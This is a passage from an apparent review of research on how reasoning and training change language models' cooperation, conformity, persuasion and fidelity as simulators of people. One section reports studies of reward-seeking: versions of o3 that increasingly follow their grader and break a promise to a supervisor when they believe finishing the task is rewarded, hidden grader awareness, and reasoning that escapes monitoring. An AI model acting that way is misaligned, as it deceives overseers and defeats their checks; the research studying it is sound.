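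However, both models are instruction-tuned and neither has a trained thinking stage, so this study is not evidence about reasoning-trained models. "High reasoning" here can only mean that one model is better at reasoning tasks. The models also come from different developers, so the result could equally be due to differences between Alibaba's training and Meta's. Groups did much better when agents exchanged specific numerical commitments instead of vague slogans, which suggests that some of the failure came from poor coordination.

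### Newer models with little thinking

In the harmony game, cooperating always earns more, but only the newer models had always cooperated. De Melo and colleagues set the thinking effort of the three newer models to the minimum and had each model play each of the 18 conditions once. The models defected once in 54 games.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 made that defection in round five, after its partner had chosen the selfish project four times in a row. Its explanation was that switching might give it "leverage" and persuade the partner to cooperate. In the harmony game, switching would lose Claude four of its seven points for the round unless the partner changed course, though the same idea is sensible in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. GPT-5.2 always cooperated, but its explanations became less exact. It sometimes called cooperation weakly dominant, meaning never worse, when cooperation was better in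 every case.

So the newer models needed very little thinking during the game to outperform the older ones, and most of their advantage must have come from training. De Melo and colleagues conclude more cautiously that the difference "may partly reflect capabilities acquired during training". Training here includes everything that changed between the generations, not just reinforcement learning on mathematics and code.

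The check also provides less evidence about selfishness than about competence. Finding the best move in the harmony game takes two simple comparisons of payoffs, which a capable model may manage without writing out its reasoning. De Melo and colleagues didn't repeat the prisoner's dilemma at low effort, so they couldn't see whether GPT-5.2 would still defect in every last round with a generous partner. If it had cooperated, that would have suggested that thinking caused the defection. Minimum effort also doesn't rule out thinking, and the models still wrote explanations of their moves.

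In the same experiment, all three newer models evidently recognised the prisoner's dilemma. The instructions describe an investment in a green or a blue project, but the models explained moves in the game by naming tit-for-tat, a strategy made famous by research on it. They didn't apply the lessons of that research blindly to the harmony game, which uses the same two projects, and defected there only once, at low effort. The older models, by contrast, seem to have confused the two games.

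### Cooperation before instruction tuning

Examining a model's internal activity is a more direct way to look for causes. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) did this in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*. They first had four instruction-tuned models play 50-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves. The models answered with one word, reasoned step by step before answering, or had the option to reason privately before answering. The table shows approximate cooperation rates, converted from the paper's measure of distance from mutual defection by assuming that both copies cooperated equally often.

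| Model | One-word answer, % | Step by step, % | Optional private reasoning, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 2 | 22 |
| Llama 3 70B | 100 | 0 | 47 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100 | 22 | 42 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100 | 15 | 67 |

For the three larger models, writing out steps ended most cooperation, much as it did for GPT-4o. The size of the effect depended on how the prompt asked for reasoning, although results with private reasoning varied widely between runs. The prompt also told the models to maximise their own payoff and stated that mutual defection is the equilibrium, so a model that writes out steps might simply repeat that statement. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos removed the statement and found almost no change, but only for one-word answers.

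To see where the cooperation came from, they used a *logit lens*, which converts the activity at each layer of a network into the word the model would produce if it stopped there. In Llama 3 8B, "Defect" was the more likely word in the early and middle layers. The probability of "Cooperate" then rose to 95 per cent in the late layers and fell to 39 per cent at the last layer. In the pretrained version, which has had no instruction tuning, it reached about 99 per cent, and "Cooperate" remained the more likely word through the last layer.

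If that is typical, models get their cooperative tendency from pretraining, and instruction tuning restrains it. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos suggest that the model absorbs the tendency from the generally cooperative tone of human writing. Downes and colleagues cite this result against the idea that excess cooperation comes from alignment training. But the comparison covers only one model and one game, and the pretrained model never played any rounds. The instruction-tuned version of that model, Llama 3 8B, hardly cooperated when it played, and the researchers didn't examine pretrained versions of the three models that always cooperated.

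The final-layer probabilities don't match the models' behaviour when they reason step by step, although the paper also argues that they do. Llama 3 70B had the highest probability of cooperating, at 82 per cent, but almost never cooperated after writing out steps. The paper mistakes its score of zero for full cooperation, when on the paper's scale zero means that play matched the equilibrium. The probabilities fit the one-word answers better, which makes sense because the lens measures them before the model has written anything. Llama 3 70B was therefore strongly inclined to cooperate at first, and its written reasoning reversed that. This reversal is better evidence for the effect of thinking than the match the paper reports.

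Much of the models' inclination to cooperate depends on what the options are called. When the researchers replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square" but kept the payoffs, the three larger models' cooperation rates fell from about 100 per cent to between 36 and 52 per cent, and the late swing inside Llama 3 8B disappeared. Consistent with this, Affonso found that many instruction-tuned models rarely cooperated when the options were labelled with neutral letters.

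Llama 3 8B seems to have defected because the prompt named the game. It cooperated in 2 per cent of rounds when the prompt named the prisoner's dilemma, and in about half when the prompt described a neutral task with identical payoffs and the same two action words. This also makes it hard to call Llama 3 8B intuitively altruistic, as the study of delayed returns does, because the model can look generous in one game and selfish in another with the same training.

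Recognizing a familiar scenario can also lead a newer model to cooperate to its own detriment. In one version of the experiment by Downes and colleagues, each agent started with 50 units and used 20 per period to survive, so it had to draw an average of at least 13.75 per period to last all eight periods. The instructions described a shared stock that the group could exhaust, but the program granted every request in full, and no agent's withdrawals could affect another's survival. Claude Sonnet 4.6 drew an average of 13.4, and 13 of its 60 agents ran out of units. Downes and colleagues think it was following a familiar story about preserving a common resource instead of responding to the payoffs. It may also have believed the instructions and tried to protect the others, since it couldn't have known that the danger wasn't real.

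### What reinforcement learning changes

Comparing two copies of the same pretrained model would settle most of this question. One copy would get ordinary instruction tuning, and the other would get the same tuning followed by reinforcement learning on mathematics or code. Both would play the same games, with and without written reasoning. Li and Shirado, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, de Melo and colleagues, and Affonso all used models as their developers released them, so none of them made this comparison. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos compared a model before and after instruction tuning but had no version trained with reinforcement learning.

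Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, followed a single model through reinforcement learning, but didn't test it in social games. They studied four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model was learning to do what its *grader* (the automated process that scores its answers) rewards, even when its users or developers want something else.

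This is hard to observe, because a model that follows its grader's preferences behaves the same as one that follows its developer's when those preferences agree. The researchers therefore trained copies of each version on invented documents in which the two disagreed. One copy might read that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones, while another read the reverse. If the first copy then used more double quotation marks than the second, the model was following the grader's preference, since neither style is better and there was no other reason for the copies to differ.

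Across 14 coding tests, later versions of the model sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. The trend was absent or much weaker when the documents described a conflict between users and leadership, or between either group and European law, so the model wasn't just becoming more responsive to any authority. The increase was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

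Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often each version broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task, % | Documents say the grader rewards honesty, % |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 | 24 |
| Late in training | 87 | 9 |

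More training made the model's honesty depend more on what it believed its grader wanted. When it believed that honesty counted, the late version kept its promise more often than the early one, so the training did not make it uniformly less honest. A similar tendency could raise or lower contributions in a public goods game. The model might treat the points as its score and keep them, or guess that the researchers were checking for good behaviour and contribute. OpenAI notes that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests, so this possibility is realistic.

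The supervisor is the closest thing to another agent in this study, but it has no payoffs and makes no choices that the model must anticipate. Højmark and colleagues also limit their claims to the tasks they tested, and suggest that a model trained heavily on code may think about graders more when coding than in conversation. Their results make it plausible, but do not show, that reinforcement learning produces score-seeking in games.

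Not all such training appears to increase reward-seeking. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. It found no such increase. Those versions would also suit the missing experiment on games.

### How a trait can spread without being rewarded

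Practice on equations could still change a model's social behaviour indirectly. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how with the *Price equation*, which biologists use to track the spread of traits under natural selection. In a simplified form, where training raises the probability of each answer in proportion to its reward, the change in how common a trait is equals

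*Δz = Cov(w, z) / w̄*

where *z* is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, *w* is the reward, and *w̄* is the average reward. The covariance is positive when answers with the trait tend to earn more.

Suppose a model looks for a quantity to maximise in 20 per cent of its attempts at mathematics problems. If those attempts succeed 60 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent, the average reward is 0.44. After one update that weights attempts by their reward, the habit appears in 0.12/0.44, or about 27 per cent, of attempts. It spreads because it accompanies success, even though it isn't itself rewarded. Soubki and colleagues found that their full version of this calculation closely tracked how traits changed in language models during reinforcement learning.

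Mathematics training can't make generosity more or less common in quite this way, because an attempt at an equation is neither generous nor selfish. It would have to change generosity through some other habit that does appear in mathematics, such as treating the numbers in a problem as something to maximise. No one has yet tested whether that habit carries over to games with other players.

Variety in training may matter too. In the simple mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and enough variety can make it dominant even if it is rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This framework could help test such hypotheses. Neither work measures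 how models treat other agents. But if varied training does favour reward-seeking, the effect of reasoning training should depend on the mix of tasks, which could be one reason models from different developers behave differently.

### Reasoning that doesn't appear in the text

A model's chain of thought may not show why it defected. The model can give a reason that didn't affect its choice, as de Melo and colleagues acknowledge about the explanations they collected, or leave out one that did. In tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, two of the o3 versions studied by Højmark and colleagues reasoned about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent.

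Højmark and colleagues also cite work by Anthropic that examined models' internal activity instead of their text. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed signs of being aware of a grader although neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's researchers altered the model's internal representation of the grader, which changed its behaviour and lowered the reward it earned in training. This is evidence that the representation was influencing the model's behaviour, and it doesn't depend on the chain of thought mentioning a grader.

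The same problem affects experiments that turn thinking off. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Comparing four payoffs is easy by comparison, so a recent model that behaves the same way with thinking on and off may have done the same calculation both times. Finding no difference is therefore becoming less informative, although a large difference, such as Qwen3's, is still informative.

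A better test for hidden calculation is to change the payoffs while thinking is off, because a model that isn't using the payoffs should not change its behavior. In the gossip experiment by Zhu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave far more often when future points counted for more, even with thinking off.

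## How reasoning changes conformity and persuasion

Other agents can influence a model through what they say as well as through payoffs, and reasoning may affect these two kinds of influence differently. In a public goods game, a model that reasons can work out that it will earn more by keeping its points. When peers contradict a model about a fact, reasoning may let it check the answer itself. That should make it less likely to accept false claims, without making it less likely to accept valid corrections.

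### Answering alone, then among peers

Most conformity experiments on language models adapt one that the psychologist Solomon Asch ran in the 1950s. Participants had to say which of three lines matched a fourth, after a group of actors had all named the same wrong line. They followed the actors about a third of the time.

In the version for language models, the model first answers a question alone. It then sees the question again with answers from several peers, who all choose the same wrong option, and answers a second time. The *conformity rate* is how often the model adopts the peers' wrong answer, usually counting only questions it got right alone. Researchers normally script the peers' answers, which puts every model under the same pressure but rules out real discussion.

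Some experiments let the model see its first answer while others start a fresh conversation, and this can greatly change how often it conforms. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) had three peers assert a wrong answer to Qwen3.5-4B. The model conformed on 8 per cent of questions when it could see its earlier answer and on 89 per cent when it couldn't. Conformity rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and the useful comparisons are between conditions in the same experiment.

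### Two reasons to give way

In 1955, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons why people conform. In *informational* conformity, a person follows others because they may know better. In *normative* conformity, a person follows others to avoid conflict or be accepted. A test with factual questions can't easily separate the two.

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) gave six models a question with no right answer. Each model took part in an imaginary twenty-person meeting to decide whether to display a banana or an apple. The prompt told the model that it preferred one fruit and that others it had asked preferred the other fruit. In some trials the vote was anonymous, and in others everyone would see how each participant voted. Making the vote public gives the model no new information about the fruit,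 so any extra conformity it causes is normative.

Four of the six models conformed more when the vote was public. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to publicity alone, but it conformed much more often when the prompt added that the vote would affect later evaluations. It also conformed more when the same people would keep working together. Five models conformed more in a test of informational conformity, where the prompt said that the others had seen the room's wall colour and lighting. Llama 3.1 8B didn't respond to any of these changes.

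Bito and colleagues didn't compare models with thinking on and off, so we can't tell from their study whether reasoning reduces normative conformity. There is some reason to doubt that it would, because a model can use reasoning to check a fact, but a preference for apples has no correct answer to check. Reasoning about consequences might even lead a model to conclude that agreeing has little downside and keeps the group happy.

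Ni and Zou studied whether a model that gives way to its peers has changed its answer internally or only in what it writes. They used questions that need an unstated intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família is located. To answer "Madrid", the model has to work out "Spain". The peers all say "Rome". The models had to answer by completing a sentence, without reasoning first.

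Ni and Zou used a method related to the logit lens and found traces of the original intermediate step in models that had switched to the peers' answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, that step appeared among the 100 highest-ranked words 85 percentage points more often than an unrelated entity did. The gap was 22 to 24 points in two other models and only 3 in Llama 3.1 8B. When the model's earlier answer was hidden, the gap was between 25 and 43 points in all four models.

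This is weaker than evidence of private disagreement, because the question mentions the Sagrada Família and a model may compute "Spain" from it regardless of its final answer. But strengthening the representation of the original step restored the original answer in both Qwen models, though not in Gemma. In the Qwen models, at least, the information needed to resist the majority was still present and could affect the answer.

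### Who the majority is

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested whether conformity depends on who the peers are. They gave twelve models nine kinds of task, from comparing line lengths to multi-step logic, and had seven peers agree on a wrong answer. In some trials, the prompt assigned the model to a group and labelled each peer as a member of that group or another. The groups were Blue and Green, AI and human, or different model families.

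Some trials also included an ally, a single peer who gave the correct answer. The table shows conformity rates averaged over the three kinds of group.

| Wrong majority | Answer only, % | Written reasoning first, % |
|---|---|---|
| No group labels | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| Model's own group | 16.7 | 8.1 |
| Other group | 7.6 | 5.6 |
| Own group, with an ally from the other group | 21.4 | 8.0 |
| Other group, with an ally from the model's own group | 5.2 | 3.9 |

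Without written reasoning, the models followed their own group more and the other group less. A 1990 experiment on people by Abrams and colleagues found the same pattern with much larger effects. Conformity rose from 32 to 58 per cent with the participant's own group and fell to 8 per cent with another. For the models, the meaningless colours had a stronger effect than real differences between models, cutting conformity to the other group to 4.2 per cent. A human majority influenced the models about as much as an unlabelled one.

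In Asch's experiment, a single actor who gave the right answer reduced conformity to about 5.5 per cent. But a correct answer from the other group made the language models more likely to follow their own group's mistake. In a system that combines models from several companies, labelling the model that is right as an outsider could therefore make the others more likely to repeat a mistake.

To test the effect of reasoning, Soffer and colleagues changed only the answer instructions, asking the model to explain its reasoning before choosing a letter instead of giving only the letter. This cut conformity to an unlabelled majority from 13.3 to 6.7 per cent, and the average effects of which group the majority belonged to were no longer statistically significant. Small effects remained for Blue and Green, and an ally from the model's own group still helped the model resist the other group.

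The preference for the model's own group raised conformity by about a quarter without reasoning and still by about a fifth with it, but the second increase is hard to detect because the model conformed little when it reasoned. By contrast, the discount on the other group's answers shrank more in relative terms, from about two fifths to a sixth.

All twelve models are instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Gemma or Qwen, so the experiment measures the effect of prompting a model to reason, not the effect of reasoning training. The same limitation applies to Li and Shirado's test of GPT-4o.

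### The cost of resisting

A model that completely ignored its peers would never conform, but it couldn't learn from them either. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, measured resistance and receptivity to peers in 23 open-weight models. *Resistance* is how often a model keeps a correct answer when four peers agree on a wrong one. *Receptivity* is how often it drops a wrong answer when four peers agree on the right one.

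When the group gave a wrong answer, models gave up 22.8 per cent of their correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They gave up 54.8 per cent on GPQA, a harder science test, and 71.0 per cent on SimpleQA, a test of recalling short facts without answer options. Some of these correct answers were probably lucky guesses. Of the MMLU answers that models had already kept against one wrong peer, they gave up 14.7 per cent against four.

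Conformity on MMLU ranged from 1.8 per cent for Yi-1.5-34B-Chat to 83.7 per cent for DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat, a much wider range than any change of prompt produced. More accurate models conformed less, while model size made no difference. As with cooperation, the choice of model seems to matter more than whether the prompt asks it to reason.

Hussain and Nielbo then tried five prompts meant to reduce conformity without asking for written reasoning. Every prompt that reliably raised resistance to wrong majorities on a test also lowered receptivity to right ones. The strongest, an instruction to "reconsider the question carefully on its own merits", raised resistance on MMLU from 74.9 to 82.8 per cent but cut receptivity from 59.6 to 44.3 per cent. A model that can't check the answer can't tell a wrong majority from a right one, so instructing it to rely on itself makes it reject both more often.

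Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the peers are right. Suppose one agent sees four peers' answers and then gives the group's final answer. The table applies the MMLU averages to 1,000 hypothetical questions on which all four peers disagree with the agent's first answer, and either they or the agent is right. The "stubborn" agent is the one told to reconsider.

| Who is right at first | Correct final answers, ordinary agent | Correct final answers, stubborn agent |
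|---|---|---|
| Agent on 400, colleagues on 600 | 657 | 597 |
| Agent on 800, colleagues on 200 | 718 | 751 |

In the first row, the stubborn agent keeps 32 more of its own correct answers but rejects 92 more of the other agents' correct answers. It helps the group only if it is right in more than about 66 per cent of these disagreements.

That condition is hard to meet. If all five agents are right 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, then in 1,000 questions the agent will be wrong while the other four are right about 82 times. The reverse will happen about once. If the agent is stubborn, the group then gets about 12 fewer answers right. Stubbornness helps when the other agents tend to make the same mistakes, as copies of one model may, or when someone has planted a false answer.

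Written reasoning can avoid the trade-off, but only on some questions. In each table cell, the first figure is without reasoning and the second is with a prompt to work through the question step by step.

| Questions | Resistance, % | Receptivity, % |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects with answers a model can derive | 70.7 → 77.9 | 62.9 → 72.5 |
| MMLU subjects that depend on recall | 76.3 → 77.1 | 57.9 → 56.7 |
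| GPQA | 41.1 → 45.8 | 70.0 → 60.0 |
| SimpleQA | 17.8 → 23.7 | 94.3 → 86.9 |

In subjects such as mathematics and physics, a model can work out the answer and compare it with its peers' answers. This helps it reject wrong answers and accept right ones. Reasoning can't recover a forgotten date, and on GPQA these models often failed to complete a correct derivation. In both cases, reasoning mostly made them less likely to change their answers. Hussain and Nielbo divided the MMLU subjects after seeing the overall pattern, which could have biased the result, but a rater who knew nothing about the study agreed with them on 56 of the 57 subjects.

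Smaller models benefit less from reasoning. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with six peers. When all the peers were wrong, the models abandoned 63.9 per cent of their correct answers, and asking them to reason step by step reduced this to 36.5 per cent. But it also made them less likely to correct their own mistakes, even when all six peers gave the right answer.

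One reason may be the timing of the reasoning. Qu and colleagues asked models to reason both before and after seeing their peers' answers, and the earlier reasoning stayed in the conversation. A model that had already argued for a wrong answer could then keep relying on that argument. Hussain and Nielbo's models started reasoning only after seeing the peers' answers, so they had no earlier argument to rely on.

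### Persuasion with thinking on and off

Arguments are a stronger form of influence than bare answers. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) had models argue with one another and directly tested the effect of trained thinking. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Tencent's Hunyuan-7B took part with thinking on and with it off. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned, while Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B had no thinking stage.

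Zhao and colleagues had the persuader argue for a wrong answer as if it were true on nearly 10,000 MMLU questions. The target saw the argument and then answered. The researchers counted only questions that the target had answered correctly without the argument. The *persuasion rate* is how often the target switched to the persuader's answer, and the *remain rate* is how often it kept its own. They used the same measures for 1,000 debatable claims, where the persuader tried to move the target one step between support, neutrality and opposition.

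Targets were harder to persuade with thinking turned on. On the factual questions, thinking lowered the persuasion rate by an average of 3.4 percentage points when the persuader sent only its argument. When a reasoning persuader also sent its chain of thought, the reduction was 10.4 points. Thinking also reduced persuasion on matters of opinion. In one test that scored agreement from 1 to 5, Hunyuan moved an average of 53 per cent of the way to the persuader's position with thinking on, compared with 87 per cent with it off.

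Prompting instruction-tuned targets to think step by step also helped, but less. This supports the prompting results and suggests that trained thinking protects better than prompted thinking. But the two comparisons use different models, and the printed prompt includes an instruction to reply with one letter and no explanation, which may have limited how much the instruction-tuned models reasoned.

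The effect of reasoning on persuaders depended on whether the target could read it. When the reasoning was private, it lowered persuasion rates by 8.7 points for Gemini and 2.4 for Qwen3, and raised them by 1.7 for Hunyuan. Adding the chain of thought to the message raised the rate by 21 points on average. Zhao and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more persuasive and more resistant to persuasion, but the claim about persuasiveness holds only when the reasoning is visible. Many commercial systems hide the raw chain of thought, so the risk of increased persuasion is greatest where a designer passes it between agents.

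Visible reasoning also persuaded mainly through factors other than its logic. In another test, the researchers had Hunyuan try to persuade Qwen2.5-7B, but replaced Hunyuan's chain of thought with other text.

| Sent along with the argument | Persuasion rate, % |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3 |
| Hunyuan's own reasoning | 65.8 |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3 |
| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6 |
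| Its conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9 |
| Gemini's reasoning about the same question | 32.4 |

Most of the gain in persuasion came from length, and repeating the conclusion worked better than giving reasons for it. Even a single statement of the conclusion surrounded by padding persuaded the target about 73 per cent of the time. Content also mattered, because Gemini's reasoning reduced persuasion. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to flawed or contradictory reasoning, but Gemini may also have noted in its reasoning that the answer it was ordered to defend was false. These results come from one pair of small models, and larger ones may be less easily persuaded by padding.

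Influence doesn't pass predictably along a chain of agents. Qwen3-32B persuaded Hunyuan (thinking off) on 54.2 per cent of factual questions when it argued directly, but on only 19.6 per cent when Llama 3 8B was the intermediary. Llama argued for whichever answer it held after Qwen3's argument, so influence could be lost because Qwen3 didn't persuade Llama or because Llama argued badly. On debatable claims, one chain did slightly better than direct persuasion, at 65.5 compared with 63.9 per cent, though a gap that small could be due to chance. Larger networks can also have other effects, such as one model's convention spreading through a population.

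The persuader in the factual test was always wrong, so the test can't show whether trained thinking also makes a model reject correct arguments. The correct answer was always option A and the false one option D. Swapping them changed the rates but preserved the pattern across models.

### Reasoning-trained models under pressure in 2026

Newer tests of reasoning-trained models agree only partly with the prompting results. Hussain and Nielbo's study includes one model that always reasons, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. When the group was wrong, the model gave up 5.1 per cent of its correct answers on MMLU and 21.7 per cent on GPQA, well below the averages for all 23 models. It gave up 57.6 per cent on SimpleQA, which fits the finding that reasoning helps little with recall. But Yi-1.5-34B-Chat, which has no trained reasoning, resisted the group better on both multiple-choice tests, MMLU and GPQA, so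 gpt-oss-20b's low rates there are weak evidence that reasoning training reduces conformity.

In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) found no significant difference between reasoning and instruction-tuned models under pressure from a user. Six models judged whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine, and the user then contradicted each judgement. The three reasoning models (o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1) abandoned a correct judgement in 17.3 per cent of trials, compared with 21.5 per cent for the three instruction-tuned models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and V3).

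But those percentages count all trials, and the reasoning models started with more correct judgements to lose. Based on each model's accuracy in the single-turn test, the reasoning models abandoned about 27 per cent of their correct judgements, compared with 39 per cent for the others. The difference comes from the Anthropic and DeepSeek pairs, as both OpenAI models abandoned about a quarter.

Neither reading is reliable, because the published figures conflict. Because there were only two possible verdicts, the reported changes of mind should have lowered accuracy by about 13 points on average, but Jittham reports a drop of 6.3 points. Giving in to a user may also differ from giving in to peers, since training on human approval can directly reward agreeing with the user.

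*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) is the closest match to the standard test. It used one version of DeepSeek V4 Flash with thinking off and on. Groups of agents worked on a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Each agent began with the answer a real person had given before a group discussion. Shao ran 100 groups twice, once with the agents unable to see one another's messages and once with the messages visible.

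| | Groups agreeing on the correct answer, % | Groups agreeing on a wrong answer, % |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off, messages hidden | 26.3 | 4.7 |
| Thinking off, messages visible | 55.0 | 32.0 |
| Thinking on, messages hidden | 91.0 | 0 |
| Thinking on, messages visible | 88.3 | 11.7 |

When agents could see one another's messages, wrong agreement rose by 27 points with thinking off and by 12 with it on. Total agreement rose by 56 points with thinking off and 9 with it on, but that contrast exaggerates the difference because the groups with thinking on already agreed 91 per cent of the time and couldn't gain more than 9 points. Thinking therefore gave some protection, as it did in the prompting studies, but peers could still lead reasoning agents into a shared mistake.

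Only 17.1 per cent of the reasoning agents kept their assigned answer throughout the main version of the discussion, compared with 34.6 per cent of the others, so they were not simply more stubborn. Most of their changes were towards the correct answer. They seem to have solved the puzzle themselves, which also protected models in the subjects where Hussain and Nielbo found that reasoning helped.

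That protection depended on the agents solving the puzzle correctly. When Shao replaced the puzzle's letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", 74.0 per cent of the reasoning groups agreed on a wrong answer. Shao didn't repeat this version with the messages hidden, so the agents may have misled one another or made the same mistake separately.

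## Whether reasoning models simulate groups of people more faithfully

Shao's reasoning agents mostly solved the card puzzle, even when they started from a wrong answer that a real person had given. This is good behaviour in an assistant, but it makes the agents poor imitations of those people. Researchers increasingly want models that imitate people, because they run surveys, economic experiments and policy negotiations on language models to avoid the slow and expensive work of recruiting participants.

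### Solvers and samplers

Andric (2026), in *Diversity Without Fidelity*, calls a model that looks for the best move a *solver* and a model that stands in for people a *sampler*. A sampler has to reproduce the range of things people do, in roughly the same proportions, including late concessions, bad deals and mistakes. Its *simulation fidelity* is how closely the distribution of its behaviour matches that of people.

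A model can predict individuals fairly well and still simulate a group badly. People cooperate in about 37 per cent of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, so a model that always defects matches a randomly chosen person's choice 63 per cent of the time, which is the best any fixed answer can do. But in a simulated population of such agents, nobody cooperates. When real people are paired at random, at least one player cooperates in about 60 per cent of pairs, and the simulation would contain no such pairs. Adding randomness doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that flips a coin cooperates too often and ignores what its partner did.

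Reasoning training might make models worse at simulating groups of people, because it rewards correct answers rather than typical ones. But a model that reasons longer might predict more accurately what a particular person would do.

### Forecasting a crowd and acting as its members

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested 45 models on questions from 20 datasets of human answers, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and choices between gambles. They described a group of people to each model and compared its predicted distribution of answers with the real one. The comparison uses the *total variation distance* (TVD), which is half the sum of the differences between two sets of proportions. In its basic form, the score is

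*S = 100 × (1 − TVD(people, model) / TVD(people, even split))*

Suppose people choose A over B by 80 to 20. An even split is 0.30 away from that. A model that predicts 95 to 5 is 0.15 away, half as far, and scores 50. A model that predicts everyone will choose A is 0.20 away and scores only 33, although it has picked the right majority.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, and most scored under 20. More reasoning made almost no difference:

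| Model and change | Score with less reasoning | Score with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 40.80 | 39.46 |
| o4-mini, low → high effort | 27.77 | 28.99 |
| GPT-4.1, direct answer → step-by-step prompt | 34.55 | 33.11 |
| DeepSeek V3, direct answer → step-by-step prompt | 32.89 | 33.16 |

Hu and colleagues suspect that a chain of thought makes the answers too rational for questions that people settle by rule of thumb. But the models had to state a percentage for each option, which is closer to forecasting than to answering as a person, so this explanation fits less well. The result suggests that thinking doesn't improve a model's forecast of a crowd. It is weaker evidence about how a thinking model behaves when it plays one member of that crowd.

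A model's forecast of how a population will respond can differ greatly from the responses it gives when it plays the members one at a time. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (Özkan, 2026) built characters from 2,414 Turkish respondents to the World Values Survey. When a model forecast the whole population's reaction to a scenario, the most popular option received an average of 36 per cent. When the same model played 40 characters one at a time, 69 per cent of them chose the same option, and the concentration was worst where one option looked like the right answer. The forecast is not human data, but the paper also tested an election with a known result. The largest party had won 42.6 per cent of the vote, and 88.0 per cent of the simulated voters chose it. The model's direct forecast was close to the official result, probably because the model had memorised it. Özkan reports the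 same concentration among simulated individuals in every model and thinking mode.

### What post-training does to the fit

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict the behavior of individual people. They used Psych-201, a dataset of transcripts from psychology experiments with 208,021 participants, and measured the probability a model gave to each of nearly 26 million human responses. They compared pretrained (*base*) models with versions that had received further training.

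Almost every form of further training worsened the fit. Relative to the base model, the average loss was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. Both losses are small, and at most the 0.03 difference between them could come from reasoning training, which is too little to support a conclusion. However, the losses from instruction tuning have grown from 0.02 in Alibaba's Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models have improved.

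Greater consistency could explain some of this, because a model that always gives its most likely answer will fit a varied population badly even if most people would give the same answer. But if consistency were the only cause, the model's most likely answer would match people's choices as often as it did before training, and Binz and colleagues found that it matched them less often. The loss was largest in language tasks and in reasoning tasks, where people make systematic errors that training on correct answers would tend to remove from a model. Further training can instead improve the fit. Centaur, a Llama model trained on the results of human experiments, fitted people better than its base model did, even on tasks it had not seen.

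In SimBench, by contrast, instruction tuning improved most of the larger models. It raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone gave the same answer, but lowered them on the most divisive questions. Hu and colleagues trace this difference to the two training objectives. Pretraining minimises a mismatch of the form *Σ p log(p/q)*, where *p* is how common a continuation is in human text and *q* is the probability the model gives it. This becomes very large when *q* is near zero for something people do write, so the model learns to keep rare answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback in effect swaps the roles of the two distributions, so a model can drop rare answers with little penalty as long as it keeps some that raters like.

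Part of the disagreement between the two studies is about measurement. Hu and colleagues asked tuned models to write out percentages but read the base models' answers from their next-word probabilities, so some of the apparent gain may come from the tuned models' ability to follow the request.

How post-training affects a model's predictions of human decisions in games depends on whether the players have a history. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated matrix games. The base model predicted people better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. In one-shot games, the post-trained version predicted better in 57 of 71. The same reversal occurred within bargaining games, where the post-trained version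 was better in 61 comparisons and worse in 32 for the first round, but better in 4 and worse in 82 from the second round on.

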